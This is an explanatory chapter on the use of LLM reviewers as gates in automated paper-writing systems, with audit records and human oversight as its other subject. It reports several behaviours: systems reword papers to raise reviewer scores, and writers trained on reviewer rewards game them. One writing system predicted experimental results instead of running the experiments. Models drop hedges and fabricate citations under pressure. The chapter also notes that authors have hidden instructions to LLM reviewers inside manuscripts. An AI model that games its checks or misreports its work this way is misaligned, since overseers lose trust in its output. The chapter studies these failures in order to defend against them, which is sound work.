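Some writing systems send a blocked manuscript back for changes and then ask the reviewer again. Suppose an LLM reviewer gives the flood-mapping paper 5.4 out of 10, the system revises the draft, and the new score is 6.2, just above a threshold of 6. The rise could have three causes:

| Cause | What happened to the flood paper | How to test for it |
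|---|---|---|
| The paper improved | The system removed the overlap between training and test images and reran the experiment | Check whether the flaw is gone |
| Chance | The old draft would also have scored 6.2 on some runs | Review the old draft again |
| The text now suits the reviewer's tastes | The system reworded the abstract and changed nothing else | Have people who took no part in the revision compare the drafts |

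More than one cause can be at work, and the score alone can't tell them apart.

### Resubmitting an unchanged paper

Chance can carry a weak paper through a gate if the system asks often enough. Suppose a paper's scores average 3 points below the threshold on a 100-point scale. They vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2.8 points, which is what Georgantas measured for GPT-5.4 with a one-paragraph prompt. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a single review passes the paper with probability 0.142. If the reviews are also independent, then over n reviews:

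chance of at least one pass = 1 − (1 − 0.142)ⁿ

For ten reviews this is 1 − 0.858¹⁰, or 0.78. The table gives the same calculation for other papers and for the standard deviation of 0.7 that Georgantas measured for AIPR.

| Average score | SD 2.8, one review | SD 2.8, ten reviews | SD 0.7, one review | SD 0.7, ten reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point below the threshold | 36% | 99% | 8% | 55% |
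| 3 points below | 14% | 78% | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| 6 points below | 2% | 15% | Practically 0 | Practically 0 |

With the smaller standard deviation, a paper 3 points short almost never passes. Part of this advantage arises because AIPR's scores are bunched together. A paper 1 point short still passes more often than not within ten reviews.

Real scores may not meet the assumptions. Very high scores could be more common than a normal distribution predicts, which would help bad papers. A reviewer that can see its own earlier review may repeat its verdict, so the reviews would not be independent.

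Retrying has the opposite effect to chaining gates, because a paper needs only one pass from the same reviewer instead of a pass from every reviewer. Suppose 10 of 100 papers are sound and score an average of 3 points above the threshold, while the other 90 are unsound and average 3 points below it. With a standard deviation of 2.8, a single review passes about 9 sound papers and 13 unsound ones, so about 40% of the passed papers are sound. After up to ten reviews each, all 10 sound papers and about 71 unsound ones have passed, and the share falls to 12%. The gate is then almost useless, even though the reviewer is as accurate as before, because 10% of the papers were sound without any review.

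The highest score also exaggerates the paper's quality, because the highest of ten independent scores is on average about 1.5 standard deviations (4.3 points here) above the paper's true mean. Anyone who sees only that score will think the paper passed comfortably.

If the system instead averages the ten scores, the average has a standard deviation of only 0.9 points, so a paper 3 points short would pass about once in 3,000 cases. The same ten reviews can make the gate much stricter or much more lenient, depending on whether the system averages them or stops at the first passing score.

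### Low scores tend to rise anyway

Revision loops receive papers that have just scored low, and some of those scores were low by chance. If 100 equally good papers have scores that average exactly the threshold, about 50 fail the first review. If the system resubmits those 50 unchanged, about 25 pass and the average score of the 50 rises, because their low first scores were due to chance. After three reviews, about 88 of the 100 have passed. This rise in scores without any revision is regression to the mean, and it can look just like successful revision.

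The simulation in *LLM-REVal* shows why this matters. DeepSeek-R1 reviewed 100 papers by people and 100 by an LLM system, and accepted those with an average score of at least 6. DeepSeek-V3 then revised the rejected papers using the reviews, for up to five rounds of revision. (The simulation could revise a human paper only if its source files were available.)

| Rejected papers | Number revised | Score before | Score after one revision | Gain |
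|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by an LLM | 22 | 5.79 | 6.09 | 0.30 |
| Written by people | 35 | 5.66 | 6.02 | 0.36 |

The reviewer had accepted all the initial LLM-written papers by round 3, after two revisions, but was still rejecting 5% of the human-written ones after five revisions.

The main results include no control group of rejected papers resubmitted unchanged, so some of the gain may be regression to the mean. Human annotators also found evidence of real improvement. Of the 174 problems that the reviews had raised in the LLM-written papers and that changes to the text could fix, they judged that revision had improved 81 (47%). Another 56 problems needed more than a change of text. The average paper therefore moved above the threshold with most of its known problems still there.

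The LLM papers also had a flaw that no revision could fix. To save time, the system that wrote them had the model predict experimental results instead of running the experiments. A gate for scientific soundness should have stopped all 100 papers, but this one had passed them all by round 3.

The human papers that never passed don't seem to have been especially bad. ICLR's reviewers had given them scores of around 5 out of 10, and the conference had accepted one. Low-scoring human papers were more likely to discuss subjects such as bias, risk and limitations. A system that revises such a paper until it passes might tone down the criticism that is the paper's point.

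### Ten rounds of edits, with a control

*Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) included a control and used 984 papers submitted to ACL Rolling Review, the review system for the main computational-linguistics conferences. Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model, reviewed each paper on a scale from 1 to 5, edited it in response and reviewed it again, for ten rounds. The control papers were reviewed repeatedly without edits. The table compares each paper's last score with its first.

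| What the editing model could do | Higher | Same | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control) | 27% | 45% | 28% |
| Make surface edits only | 36% | 42% | 22% |
| Edit with no explicit ban on deeper changes | 31% | 44% | 25% |
| Make any change, including fabricating evidence | 36% | 36% | 28% |

Scores rose for 36% of papers after the surface edits, and for 27% of papers with no edits. The edits therefore account for about nine percentage points, plus a similar reduction in the share of papers whose scores fell. Hatzel and colleagues describe the effect as small. It was larger for papers that the conference had rejected, which are the most important ones for a gate to stop. Among these, scores rose for 42% and fell for 19% with the edits, compared with 26% and 29% in the control.

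Allowing the editing model to fabricate did not raise scores more than surface edits did. The model seldom used this permission and mostly altered the descriptions of methods instead. Hatzel and colleagues suspect that its safeguards limited how much it fabricated. Another model might fabricate more. They also suspect that the model's changes introduced contradictions that lowered some scores.

These figures probably understate what a revision loop can do, because they compare only the first and last scores. A system that stops at the first passing score benefits from its edits and from any review that happens to score high. Chance variation is common. When Hatzel and colleagues ran four open-weight models three times on the same papers, at least one score differed for 40.5% of papers, and the gap was more than half a point for 22.1%.

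Nobody asked human reviewers to score the edited papers, so it is unclear how many of the edits were improvements. But Qwen's scores were a poor guide to human opinion. Averaged over five prompts, they were 0.74 points away from the human mean, while a constant score of 2.5 for every paper would have been 0.68 points away.

### Rewording alone

Two other studies from 2026 measured what happens when a model rewrites a paper without adding new research. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei et al., 2026) tested this on 60 ICLR 2026 papers, using three reviewer models, two rewriting models and four prompts. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a 1-to-10 scale. Regression to the mean can't easily explain the rise, because the papers were a random sample, not a group selected for low scores.

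Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that AI can improve readability, but point out that nobody checked these rewrites and that no new experiment supported them. Some of the deeper edits added interpretations that the findings did not justify, which made the papers less accurate even though they scored higher.

Hatzel and colleagues adapted the second editing instruction in *Review Arcade* from Baumann and colleagues, removing the parts that might encourage deeper changes. They also used a different model to do the editing. Unlike the original, their version had no clear effect, and either difference could be responsible.

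In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 rewrite 120 ICLR 2026 papers to present the same research more favourably or less favourably. Five models, some of them also used for rewriting, reviewed the results. Making one aspect of the presentation more favourable raised the score by 0.16 points on average, and making one less favourable lowered it by 0.14. Making every aspect more favourable at once raised the score by 0.38 points when Opus did the rewriting, but only 0.03 when GPT-5.5 did.

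The gain seemed to depend heavily on the paper's starting score:

| Original score | Change, with papers grouped by the LLM reviewer's score | Change, with papers grouped by human scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | +1.42 | +0.28 |
| 4–5 | +0.51 | +0.23 |
| 6–7 | +0.19 | +0.10 |
| 8–10 | −0.88 | +0.20 (fewer than five papers) |

In the first column of changes, rewording appears to help weak papers and harm strong ones. Most of that pattern disappears when weak papers are identified by human scores, as expected if regression to the mean is the main cause. A team that tests its revision loop only on papers its own reviewer has rejected will see gains like the +1.42 and may attribute them to the revisions.

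Repeating the rewrite brought diminishing returns. Under the ordinary review prompt, Opus's first rewrite raised scores by 0.29 points, the second brought the total gain to 0.41, and a third added little. Giving Opus or GPT-5.5 a review before the second rewrite did not help, as those papers scored 0.04 points lower on average than papers rewritten twice without one. The review came from the rewriting model, though, so feedback from the reviewer that makes the decision might be more effective.

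A stricter prompt did not make the reviewers harder to sway either. Li, Wang and colleagues told them to demand concrete evidence for high ratings and not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. Scores fell by 1.36 points on average, but rewording still changed them about as much as before.

Some authors have gone further and hidden instructions to LLM reviewers in their manuscripts, which most conferences forbid, according to Baumann and colleagues.

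### When the score becomes a training reward

A revision loop adapts one manuscript to the reviewer. If a developer trains the writing model on the reviewer's scores, every later manuscript may already be adapted to the reviewer in its first draft.

CycleResearcher, a system from 2024, is an early example. Jha and colleagues describe it as a model that writes papers and is trained by reinforcement learning on feedback from a second model, CycleReviewer. In this kind of training, the reviewer scores the writing model's drafts, and the training procedure makes the writing model more likely to produce text like the high-scoring drafts.

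Training changes which of the reviewer's errors matter most. Random variation between runs is a serious problem when a system retries one paper, but over thousands of drafts it mostly averages out, while the reviewer's consistent preferences remain. If a reviewer gives an extra 0.2 points to confident conclusions, the effect is hard to notice in one paper, but training can make confident conclusions a habit. There is also no earlier version to compare, because the model adapted before it wrote the paper.

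A reviewer used to train a system is a poor measure of whether the training worked. Hatzel and colleagues cite Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." CycleReviewer's scores would probably rise whether the papers were getting better or only matching more closely what it rewards. Evidence of improvement has to come from people, or from code and data checks that were not used in the training.

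More recent work has tried to make the reward more specific. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) uses lists of grading criteria drawn from existing papers and tied to particular research goals. These should leave less room for the grader's general tastes than one overall score, because a criterion can be as specific as whether a plan includes a test on an unseen river.

But the items need checking too, and the same selection problem applies to them. A separate model scored up to three candidate samples from each paper on how well they followed a set of guidelines, and the developers kept the highest-scoring one. They report that this filtering consistently improved quality, but they measured quality using the same model's scores. Keeping the highest of three scores would raise the average even if the scores were random, so the increase doesn't show that the items are good.

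In the rewording studies, reviewers in 2026 still gave higher scores to more favourable presentations of the same research. A writing model rewarded for a higher overall score could learn to present research more favourably.

### Approval has to attach to exact words

Revision can also damage claims that have already passed. Jha and colleagues tested this with three short paragraphs based on invented data. Each paragraph was accurate and suitably cautious, and stood in for text that a manuscript owner had approved. They asked two models to make each one "more polished and compelling for a top-tier journal". A program then counted a revision as drifted if it added a number that the data didn't support, added promotional or comparative words, or removed hedges.

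| Model | Rules | Promotional words added | Cautious words removed | Revisions that drifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | None | 54 | 96 | 30 of 30 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Paper Pilot's | 0 | 29 | 19 of 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | None | 2 | 55 | 15 of 15 |
| GPT-5.2 | Paper Pilot's | 0 | 11 | 9 of 15 |

All 45 revisions drifted without Paper Pilot's rules, and 28 of 45 (62%) still drifted with them. The rules stopped the models from adding promotional words but not from dropping cautious ones.

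Jha and colleagues call the result preliminary, and it rests on only three paragraphs. Counting words is also crude, because it penalises a revision that removes a redundant "may" but misses one that changes "on this river" to "on rivers". Still, a simple request to polish was enough to strengthen the claims, without a reviewer pressing for higher scores.

Pressure to supply citations can lead models to break sourcing rules. In another preliminary test, Jha and colleagues asked for a literature review on several topics, some of which the supplied papers did not cover. Paper Pilot's rules required the models to leave a placeholder for each gap. The user then insisted that the editor would not accept placeholders and asked for real citations. GPT-4o-mini complied on 26 of 36 topics, citing papers outside the approved set, a few of them fabricated. GPT-5.2 complied on 2 of 24. An LLM reviewer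 that keeps returning a draft with the comment "this claim needs a citation" applies similar pressure, perhaps with no person watching.

Claim authorisation therefore has to apply to the exact wording of a claim, and should lapse as soon as that wording changes. Suppose the owner approves "the model found 91% of flooded pixels on one river and may work on others", and a later edit changes this to "the model finds 91% of flooded pixels and works across rivers". The number is the same and the link to the results file still works, but nobody has approved the new sentence.

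Software can detect a change by comparing the two versions, without judging whether the meaning is the same. Many changes will be harmless, and the owner can approve those quickly by reading the versions side by side. The approval should also lapse if the evidence changes, since a corrected results file can make an unchanged sentence false.

Each time the system rewords an unsupported claim and sends it back to an LLM reviewer, the claim gets another chance to pass. If the reviewer catches 80% of unsupported claims and its errors are independent, an unsupported claim submitted in five different wordings has a 67% chance of passing at least once. The reviewer should see that it has already blocked the claim, and a person should decide after a small number of attempts.

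### Every filter invites adaptation

Baumann and colleagues argue that no AI system should automate peer review unless it resists this kind of gaming. Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, agrees that gaming is a serious concern but thinks a reviewer that nobody can game is not a realistic goal.

*Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* argues that "any automated review policy that allocates attention will be gameable". Scientific quality is hard to observe, so a venue has to rely on signals it can observe, such as whether a result survives small changes to the analysis. Once those signals affect which papers get attention, authors have a reason to work on them at the expense of things the venue doesn't measure, such as better theory. Economists study this as the principal-agent problem. It arises even if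 the automated check only informs a human reviewer, because authors still benefit from doing well on it.

Hullman therefore wants the developers of review tools to state what signal they detect, what it is supposed to indicate, which assumptions connect the two, how it should affect the decision, and how authors may adapt. For a gate on the flood paper, the statement might look like this:

| Question | Answer for the flood paper's gate |
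|---|---|
| What is the signal? | An LLM reviewer's score out of 10 |
| What should it indicate? | That the methods and evidence are sound |
| What does the gate assume? | That two drafts reporting the same research get about the same score |
| How does it affect the decision? | A score of 6 or more passes |
| How might authors adapt? | By rewording the paper until it passes |

Stating the assumption this way lets the gate's operators test it. In the study by Baumann and colleagues, it was off by nearly half a point on average, enough to move many borderline papers above the threshold.

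However, stating assumptions doesn't stop anyone from exploiting them, and the claim that every filter can be gamed can hide large differences between filters. Under the ordinary prompt, Claude Opus 4.8's most favourable rewrites raised GPT-5 mini's scores by 0.47 points and GPT-5.5's by 0.09. So testing reviewers before use, as Baumann and colleagues demand, is worthwhile even if no reviewer ever fully resists such rewrites.

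Sometimes a gate is meant to make the system adapt. If a check requires every number to match the results file, the easiest honest way to pass is to correct the wrong numbers, whereas an overall score is much easier to raise without doing the underlying work. Hullman makes a related distinction between checks for basic integrity problems, such as fake citations or results that don't follow from the supplied data, and filters that try to judge scientific value. She considers current AI well suited to the integrity checks. *Can peer review survive unrestricted AI use by reviewers?*, a post on the blog where she summarised her argument, likewise recommends that venues run validated AI tools to check calculations and trace key claims to evidence.

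Revision helps, as the 81 improved problems in *LLM-REVal* show, but the benefit comes from the reviewer's comments, not from repeated verdicts. A system could revise the flood paper twenty times in response to criticism, then submit it once to a reviewer that took no part in those revisions. If that reviewer blocks the paper, the system should have to point to a specific correction, such as a new experiment or a narrower claim, before it can resubmit.

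## What must an audit record show?

To check that a resubmitted manuscript contains a real correction, an auditor needs the earlier draft, the verdict on it and the evidence behind that verdict. An audit record stores these for every gate decision. The auditor may be an editor, a colleague or the manuscript owner a year later, and should be able to answer six questions:

- What exactly did the reviewer judge?
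- Which reviewer was it?
- What evidence did it have?
- Which rule turned its output into a decision?
- Who decided?
- What changed afterwards?

### What Paper Pilot records

Jha and colleagues define two records. A log has a ten-field entry for each round of drafting or revising a section, and an evidence record has a 13-field entry for each claim.

| Question | Fields in the log | Fields in the evidence record |
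|---|---|---|
| What was judged? | Iteration ID; target section; claims introduced; claim labels | Claim ID; section ID; exact text; type of claim; label |
| Which reviewer? | LLM reviewer's output | None |
| What evidence? | Inputs used; evidence link | Type of evidence; identifier, such as a DOI, file path or hash; optional details of code, data and model |
| Which rule? | None | None |
| Who decided? | Manuscript owner's decision | Approval status; approver's role; time |
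| What changed? | Change log; open risks | Revision history; risk flag |

These fields are good for tracing a claim to its source, because they hold the claim's exact wording and a pointer to the evidence. They document the review less well. The log stores the reviewer's comments by section, and the evidence record has no field for them, so nothing firmly links a comment to the claim it concerns. The evidence record also has a field for the approver's role but not their name, which matters if the owner delegates some approvals.

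Jha and colleagues published a summary of the log for their own paper. The entry for the related-work section lists the owner's input as "Continue command" and the gate outcome as "Drafted". That entry shows an auditor that the work continued, but not whether the owner checked the section's claims. The gate approvals are in a separate file.

### What calibration needs as well

Measuring the reviewer requires six more pieces of information, starting with the exact model version. "ChatGPT" has referred to many models, so Georgantas specifies that he used the 5 March 2026 snapshot of GPT-5.4. Paper Pilot mentions a model version only as an optional detail about evidence.

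The record also needs the full prompt and settings. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, tested CrossAudit, a system in which one company's LLM checks work by another company's LLM. Adding one sentence to the auditor's rulebook, telling it to look for what the visible tests did not cover, raised the number of defective programs it flagged from 10 to 25 out of 56. In a separate test on scientific code, a reworded task description cut the share of correct programs flagged from 69% to 36%, and the share of defective ones from 88% to 73%. The model and the programs were the same, so a record of only the model's name could not explain the difference.

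The threshold applied can matter even more. One Anthropic model caught about 4% of defective programs when only the findings it marked as blocking counted, and 59% when any finding counted. The same change raised the share of correct programs flagged from 3% to 34%. Dong could compare the two rules on the same reviews because the individual findings had been recorded.

Raw scores from every run help separate chance from a change in the system. In Georgantas's main runs, a technical fault held the citation sub-score at 100. When he later measured how much scores varied between runs, he left out those runs because their configuration was different. The citation sub-score has a weight of only 0.5 out of 11.5, but a fall from 100 to 50 would lower the overall score by about 2.2 points, three times the variation he was measuring. Someone with only the overall scores could have mistaken that change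 for chance.

The record should also include failed attempts, because otherwise a paper that passed on its tenth review would look the same as one that passed on its first.

The record should also show whether the owner decided before or after seeing the LLM reviewer's verdict, because an owner who sees the verdict first may just follow it.

### One complete record

Suppose the flood paper's owner has approved the false claim that the model found 91% of flooded pixels across all rivers. A complete record might look like this, with every value invented:

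| Field | Value | Does Paper Pilot have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | R-014, results section | Yes |
| Exact text | "The model found 91% of flooded pixels across all rivers." | Yes |
| Type and label | Result; grounded fact | Yes |
| Draft | Draft 6, hash 7c1e… | Section version only |
| Reviewer | Model A, snapshot of 14 August 2026 | No |
| Prompt and settings | Claim check 12, hash b82d…, full text saved; temperature 1 (a setting for randomness); no web access | No |
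| Evidence cited | results.csv, hash 41fa…, "recall" column, value 91 | Yes |
| What the reviewer received | The sentence and the values 91, 78, 83 and 84, without row names | A list of inputs, not the exact text |
| Rule | Pass if the mean of three support scores is at least 70 | No |
| Raw scores | 66, 82, 77 (mean 75) | No separate field |
| Earlier attempts | One, worded "on every river we tested"; scores 58, 71, 63 (mean 64); blocked | Changes in wording only |
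| Owner's view before the verdict | None | No |
| Decision | L. Ortiz approved at 14:02:31 on 2 September; the verdict appeared at 14:02:10 | Decision, role and time |
| Owner's reason | "Number is in the file" | No |
| Later changes | None | Yes |
| Claims that rely on this one | D-009 in the discussion; A-003 in the abstract | No |

A flood agency then tests the method, which detects only 84% of flooded pixels. The auditor opens results.csv and recomputes its hash, which matches the record, so the file hasn't changed since the approval. Its row names show that 91% is the figure for one river and 84% is for all of them, so the claim was already false when Ortiz approved it.

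The saved input shows why the reviewer missed the error. Claim check 12 sent the numbers without the names of the rivers, so the reviewer could confirm that 91 was in the file but not what it measured. A better model would have had the same problem. The mean score rose from 64 on the earlier attempt to 75 after a change of wording, with no new evidence. Ortiz approved the claim 21 seconds after the verdict appeared and gave a reason that repeated the reviewer's check. The record contains no sign of an independent judgement, though Ortiz may still have looked at the file.

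The auditor searches for every decision made with the prompt whose hash is b82d… and finds 96 approved claims and 34 blocked ones across nine manuscripts. The auditor first checks the approved claims that cite tables with several rows, since they could contain the same mistake, and then the blocked claims, because missing row names may have led the reviewer to reject true statements. Searching by model name would work less well because it would include claims that Model A checked with a sound prompt and miss claims that another model checked with the faulty one.

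Correcting R-014 also means correcting D-009 and A-003, which the record lists as relying on it.

An auditor with only Paper Pilot's fields could discover that the claim was false, but could not identify the prompt as the cause or list the other decisions the prompt affected. A threshold of 80 would have blocked this claim, and the auditor can use the raw scores to count, without running the model again, how many true claims that threshold would also have blocked.

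### Hashes that reveal later changes

A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file's contents. Changing a single character in the file produces a different hash. For a modern method such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same hash.

MedSci Skills stores a SHA-256 hash for every input file and every table derived from it, and a separate hash for the values in each column. A command recomputes the hashes and reports any differences. If someone changed a 91 to an 84 in results.csv, the command would identify the file and the column. Nam and colleagues ran the command on a fresh copy of their release, and the hashes matched for all three demonstration projects.

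The check fails if someone can edit both the results and the list of hashes, because they can then change a number, recompute its hash and leave no trace. So at least one copy of the hashes should be stored where the system's operators cannot change it. Georgantas fixed his analysis plan in advance with a timestamped tag in a public repository, because people can forge the dates their own computers attach to changes.

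CrossAudit extends the idea from files to verdicts. When work passes, the system issues a receipt that ties the verdict to the exact versions of the work and the rulebook, and to a hash of all the findings. Someone who distrusts the operator can recompute that hash from the stored evidence. A separate ledger lists every call to a model with a hash of its prompt, so it records failed rounds too. The full prompts still need saving, because a hash can verify a saved prompt but cannot recover a lost one.

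### A ledger for criticisms

Reviewers often repeat a criticism in different words. For example, an LLM reviewer might write "the test floods may overlap with the training floods" in round one and "the evaluation lacks independence" in round three. If the system stores each review as a block of text, an auditor can't easily tell whether these comments describe one unresolved problem or two separate ones. If the criticism doesn't appear in round four, the system may have fixed the flaw, or the reviewer may not have mentioned it again.

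Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *PaperJury*, describe a system that reviews and revises computer-science papers and gives each criticism a lasting identity. It divides the manuscript into passages with fixed labels, attaches each criticism to the relevant passages and merges near-duplicates. A ledger then keeps the criticism's evidence, verdicts and edits across all rounds. Every criticism ends in one of three ways:

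- The system drops it as invalid.
- The system accepts it and may edit the text.
- The system accepts it but leaves it to the author, for example because it requires a new experiment.

The ledger also controls when the process stops. Ordinary code counts the new and closed criticisms, so no model has to judge whether its own revisions are finished. Each edit goes into the ledger and can be reversed.

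Keeping dropped criticisms is especially valuable for a gate, since wrongly dropping one can let a flaw through. Wang and colleagues had experts relabel a sample of criticisms from 12 papers without seeing the system's verdicts. The experts agreed with 34 of 39 decisions to drop a criticism, excluding cases they could not decide. The other five would have been very hard to find if the system had deleted what it rejected.

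The experts agreed with 89% of all the verdicts, and 4 of the system's 161 edits were unsafe, compared with 19 of 172 for a version of the process run by LLM judgement. These results can't be credited to the ledger alone, because Wang and colleagues measured the effects of five other components by removing them one at a time but never removed the ledger. If the system mistakes a serious criticism for a duplicate of a minor one and merges them, the serious one may disappear when the minor one is resolved, so the ledger should keep the original wording of everything it merges.

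### Formats that other software can read

If every writing system uses its own field names, an auditor who works with several systems has to learn each set. Provenance formats are a shared way to describe where something came from.

W3C PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, describes a history in terms of entities, activities and agents. In the flood example, the claim check is an activity that used two entities, draft 6 and results.csv, and generated a third, the verdict. Model A is the agent responsible for the check, and Ortiz is the agent responsible for the approval. RO-Crate packages research files together with a machine-readable description of what each file is, who made it and how it relates to the others. A journal could receive the flood paper's data, code and review records as one such package.

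Paper Pilot does not yet support either format. Jha and colleagues want to translate its evidence record into established standards, partly so that the record does not depend on any one LLM product. But translation would not supply missing information, because a valid PROV file can name the reviewer without giving its prompt or threshold.

### Do auditors find more with logs and code?

The best direct evidence comes from *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025), which tested two systems that write papers, Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist. The systems worked on an invented task, sorting sequences of coloured shapes, so they could not have seen its answers in training. An LLM auditor looked for four kinds of fault: choosing easy benchmarks, leaking test data into training, misusing metrics, and selecting results after seeing how they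 turned out.

| What the auditor received | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Final paper only | 51% | 0.48 |
| Paper, logs and code | 74% | 0.75 |

If about half the cases contained a fault, 51% is no better than guessing. The faults suggest why the paper was so uninformative. Both systems chose which experiments to report using a procedure that had access to the test results, and it favoured experiments that did well on the test even when their training or validation results were weak. A reader can't detect this from a paper that presents only the winning experiment, but can from a log of all the experiments. Both systems also sometimes created their own data or used only part of the data supplied, without mentioning it in the paper.

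Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with any research that an AI system carried out on its own. Their results support this, although the auditor was still wrong about a quarter of the time when it had access to all the material.

In a test from Dong's 2026 experiments, a simple program checked whether each number in a report matched its source. It flagged all 49 reports that were inconsistent with their results file or run log. A reader with only the report could not have made that comparison.

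Both studies measured automated auditors. Nam and colleagues leave open whether their audit trail helps human reviewers catch more errors, and they plan to test this in a blinded study. People may find a long log harder to use than an LLM does, so the benefit could be smaller for them.

### What a complete record cannot prove

Dong also created 25 reports in which the same wrong result appeared in the report, the results file and the run log. The program flagged none of them, because every number matched its source. An LLM auditor flagged 23, and a later reading found that 21 of those flags identified the real fault. A record can therefore be complete, consistent and unaltered, and still document a false result. The program is still worth keeping, because it flagged no sound item in these experiments, whereas the LLM sometimes did. Nam and colleagues similarly note that a clean result from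 one of their checks rules out one specific failure but doesn't show that the manuscript is correct.

An LLM reviewer's written reasons may be plausible but not be what determined its score. For example, a reviewer swayed by confident prose may write only about the methods. Scores for separate criteria can also influence one another. AIPR's scores for rigour and clarity correlated at 0.73 across 300 papers. Some of that is natural, because careful researchers often write clearly, but Georgantas accepts that the model may partly be fitting its sub-scores to an overall impression.

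An auditor can test a reviewer's stated reason for a score by changing the part of the manuscript it refers to. If the stated reason for marking a paper down is missing confidence intervals, the auditor can add correct intervals, run the same reviewer several times on both versions and compare the average scores. If the averages barely differ, the missing intervals were probably not the main reason.

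That test requires the same model, which the company hosting it may have withdrawn. If it has, the auditor can reconstruct the decision from the saved prompt, input, output and rule, but cannot rerun it. Running a newer model shows only what that model would decide. A journal that expects to need reruns can use an open-weight model and archive a copy, along with the software that runs it. Even then, one rerun may not reproduce the original score because of randomness, so the auditor should compare the new score with the spread of the stored scores.

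### Confidentiality and cost

A complete record contains unpublished manuscripts, private reviews and sometimes sensitive data, so a leak could do more harm than the loss of a single draft. The prompts are also sensitive, because authors who know exactly what a reviewer checks for can write to suit it.

As one compromise, Georgantas released AIPR's scores, the conference decisions and his analysis code, but not the manuscripts, the full reviews or the prompts. Editors and auditors can ask to see the reviews and prompts in confidence.

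Releasing part of an audit record can also identify papers the auditor meant to keep anonymous. Georgantas left the lowest-scoring paper unnamed as a courtesy to its authors, but his released table lists every score next to the paper's public identifier, so anyone can look it up. ICLR had already made these submissions public. A journal that published the same table for confidential submissions would do much more damage.

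A journal could instead publish hashes of its prompts and records and keep the contents in a restricted archive. An auditor who later gains access can confirm that nobody has altered them. For very short entries, the system should add a random secret before hashing, because otherwise anyone could hash "approve" and "reject" and see which matches. If an author asks the journal to delete a rejected manuscript, the journal can keep the hash and use it to verify a copy that the author supplies in a later dispute.

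Storing text is cheap. PaperJury's models read and write an average of 6.76 million tokens (words or parts of words) per paper, which is about 5 million words, or 30 megabytes of plain text. The full text for 1,000 papers would fit on an inexpensive memory stick. Saving each draft once, instead of every time a model reads it, would take even less space. Large datasets cost more to copy, so a hash and a stable location may be enough for them.

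Reading the records takes the most work. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 340 hours to read everything for a single paper. Short fields, such as the prompt's hash, the threshold and the decision, make the rest usable because an auditor can search those fields and open the long files only where something looks wrong.

Software should fill in nearly all of these fields. A busy owner using Paper Pilot is unlikely to copy a model version and three raw scores by hand for each of 20 claims. The owner should have to enter only a final decision, a reason and an initial judgement made before seeing the verdict. The initial judgement takes the most time, so a system might require it only for the claims that the paper's conclusions depend on and a random sample of the rest.

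## How can drift and wrong verdicts be caught in use?

A reviewer that tests well before launch may do badly a few months later because the provider has updated the model, someone has edited the prompt, or a new kind of manuscript has started arriving. The easiest way to watch for problems is to count how often the manuscript owner overrides the reviewer, since the log already contains the owner's decisions.

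The number of overrides depends on the owner as much as on the reviewer. The LLM reviewer in the earlier example made 26 mistakes on 100 flood-mapping manuscripts, passing 18 unsound ones and blocking 8 sound ones. If the owner notices a fifth of the mistakes, the log will show about 5 overrides. It would show the same number for a reviewer that made only 5 mistakes if the owner noticed all of them. If an update then raised the first reviewer's mistakes from 26 to 40, overrides would rise only from about 5 to 8, which could easily be chance.

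### How AI input changes human judgement

Owners may miss mistakes because of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. In an experiment in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), groups of five people labelled text on a subjective task. All five agreed 8% of the time when they worked without help, and 38% of the time when the interface had already filled in GPT-4's labels. Everyone in the second case had started from the same suggestions, so the higher agreement doesn't show that the labels were more reliable.

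The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected wrong AI suggestions less often when doing so took extra work or when they viewed AI more favourably. Checking a paper's statistics takes far more work than clicking "approve", so I expect people to correct wrong verdicts less often at a gate than in a labelling task.

Asking the reviewer to explain its verdict may not help. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which summarises earlier experiments, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone. An explanation that points to a row in the results file is easier to check than a fluent paragraph about why the method is sound.

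People don't always defer, though. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews research on tools that advise judges and concludes that their effect is very modest at most. A field trial with a sample of 1,891 found no effect. The size of the bias seems to vary a lot between settings, so a gate's operators should measure it in their own. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes one way to do this by counting how often people abandon a correct first judgement after seeing a wrong output from the system. If an owner first rejects 12 unsound manuscripts and then accepts 5 of them after seeing that the reviewer passed them, the rate is 42%. Calculating this rate requires a record of the owner's judgement before they saw the verdict, which most logs don't contain.

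Two large randomised experiments have tested AI assistance in real peer review. One of them, *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul et al., 2025), randomly selected about half of 44,831 ICLR 2025 reviews for optional feedback from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The system pointed out vague comments, misunderstandings and unprofessional remarks.

| | Feedback | Control |
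|---|---|---|
| Reviews that the reviewer updated | 26.6% | 9.4% |
| Reviewers who edited a score before the authors replied | 8.1% | 7.5% |
| Papers accepted | 32.3% | 30.8% |

The first row covers only the reviews that received feedback, and the difference in acceptance rates could be due to chance. Average scores also did not change significantly more in one group than in the other. So the feedback led many reviewers to rewrite their comments, but few to change their opinion of the paper.

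That does not show that an LLM's verdict would be equally harmless. The system never saw the reviewer's scores and gave no opinion on whether to accept the paper. It also commented only after the reviewer had submitted a complete review, so the reviewer had already judged the paper independently.

Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, randomly assigned some ICML 2026 reviewers to a complete ban on LLMs and others to a policy that allowed LLMs for understanding papers and polishing text, but not for judging papers. On 940 papers that had reviewers from both groups, scores differed by 0.002 points on a six-point scale, with a 95% interval from −0.067 to 0.071.

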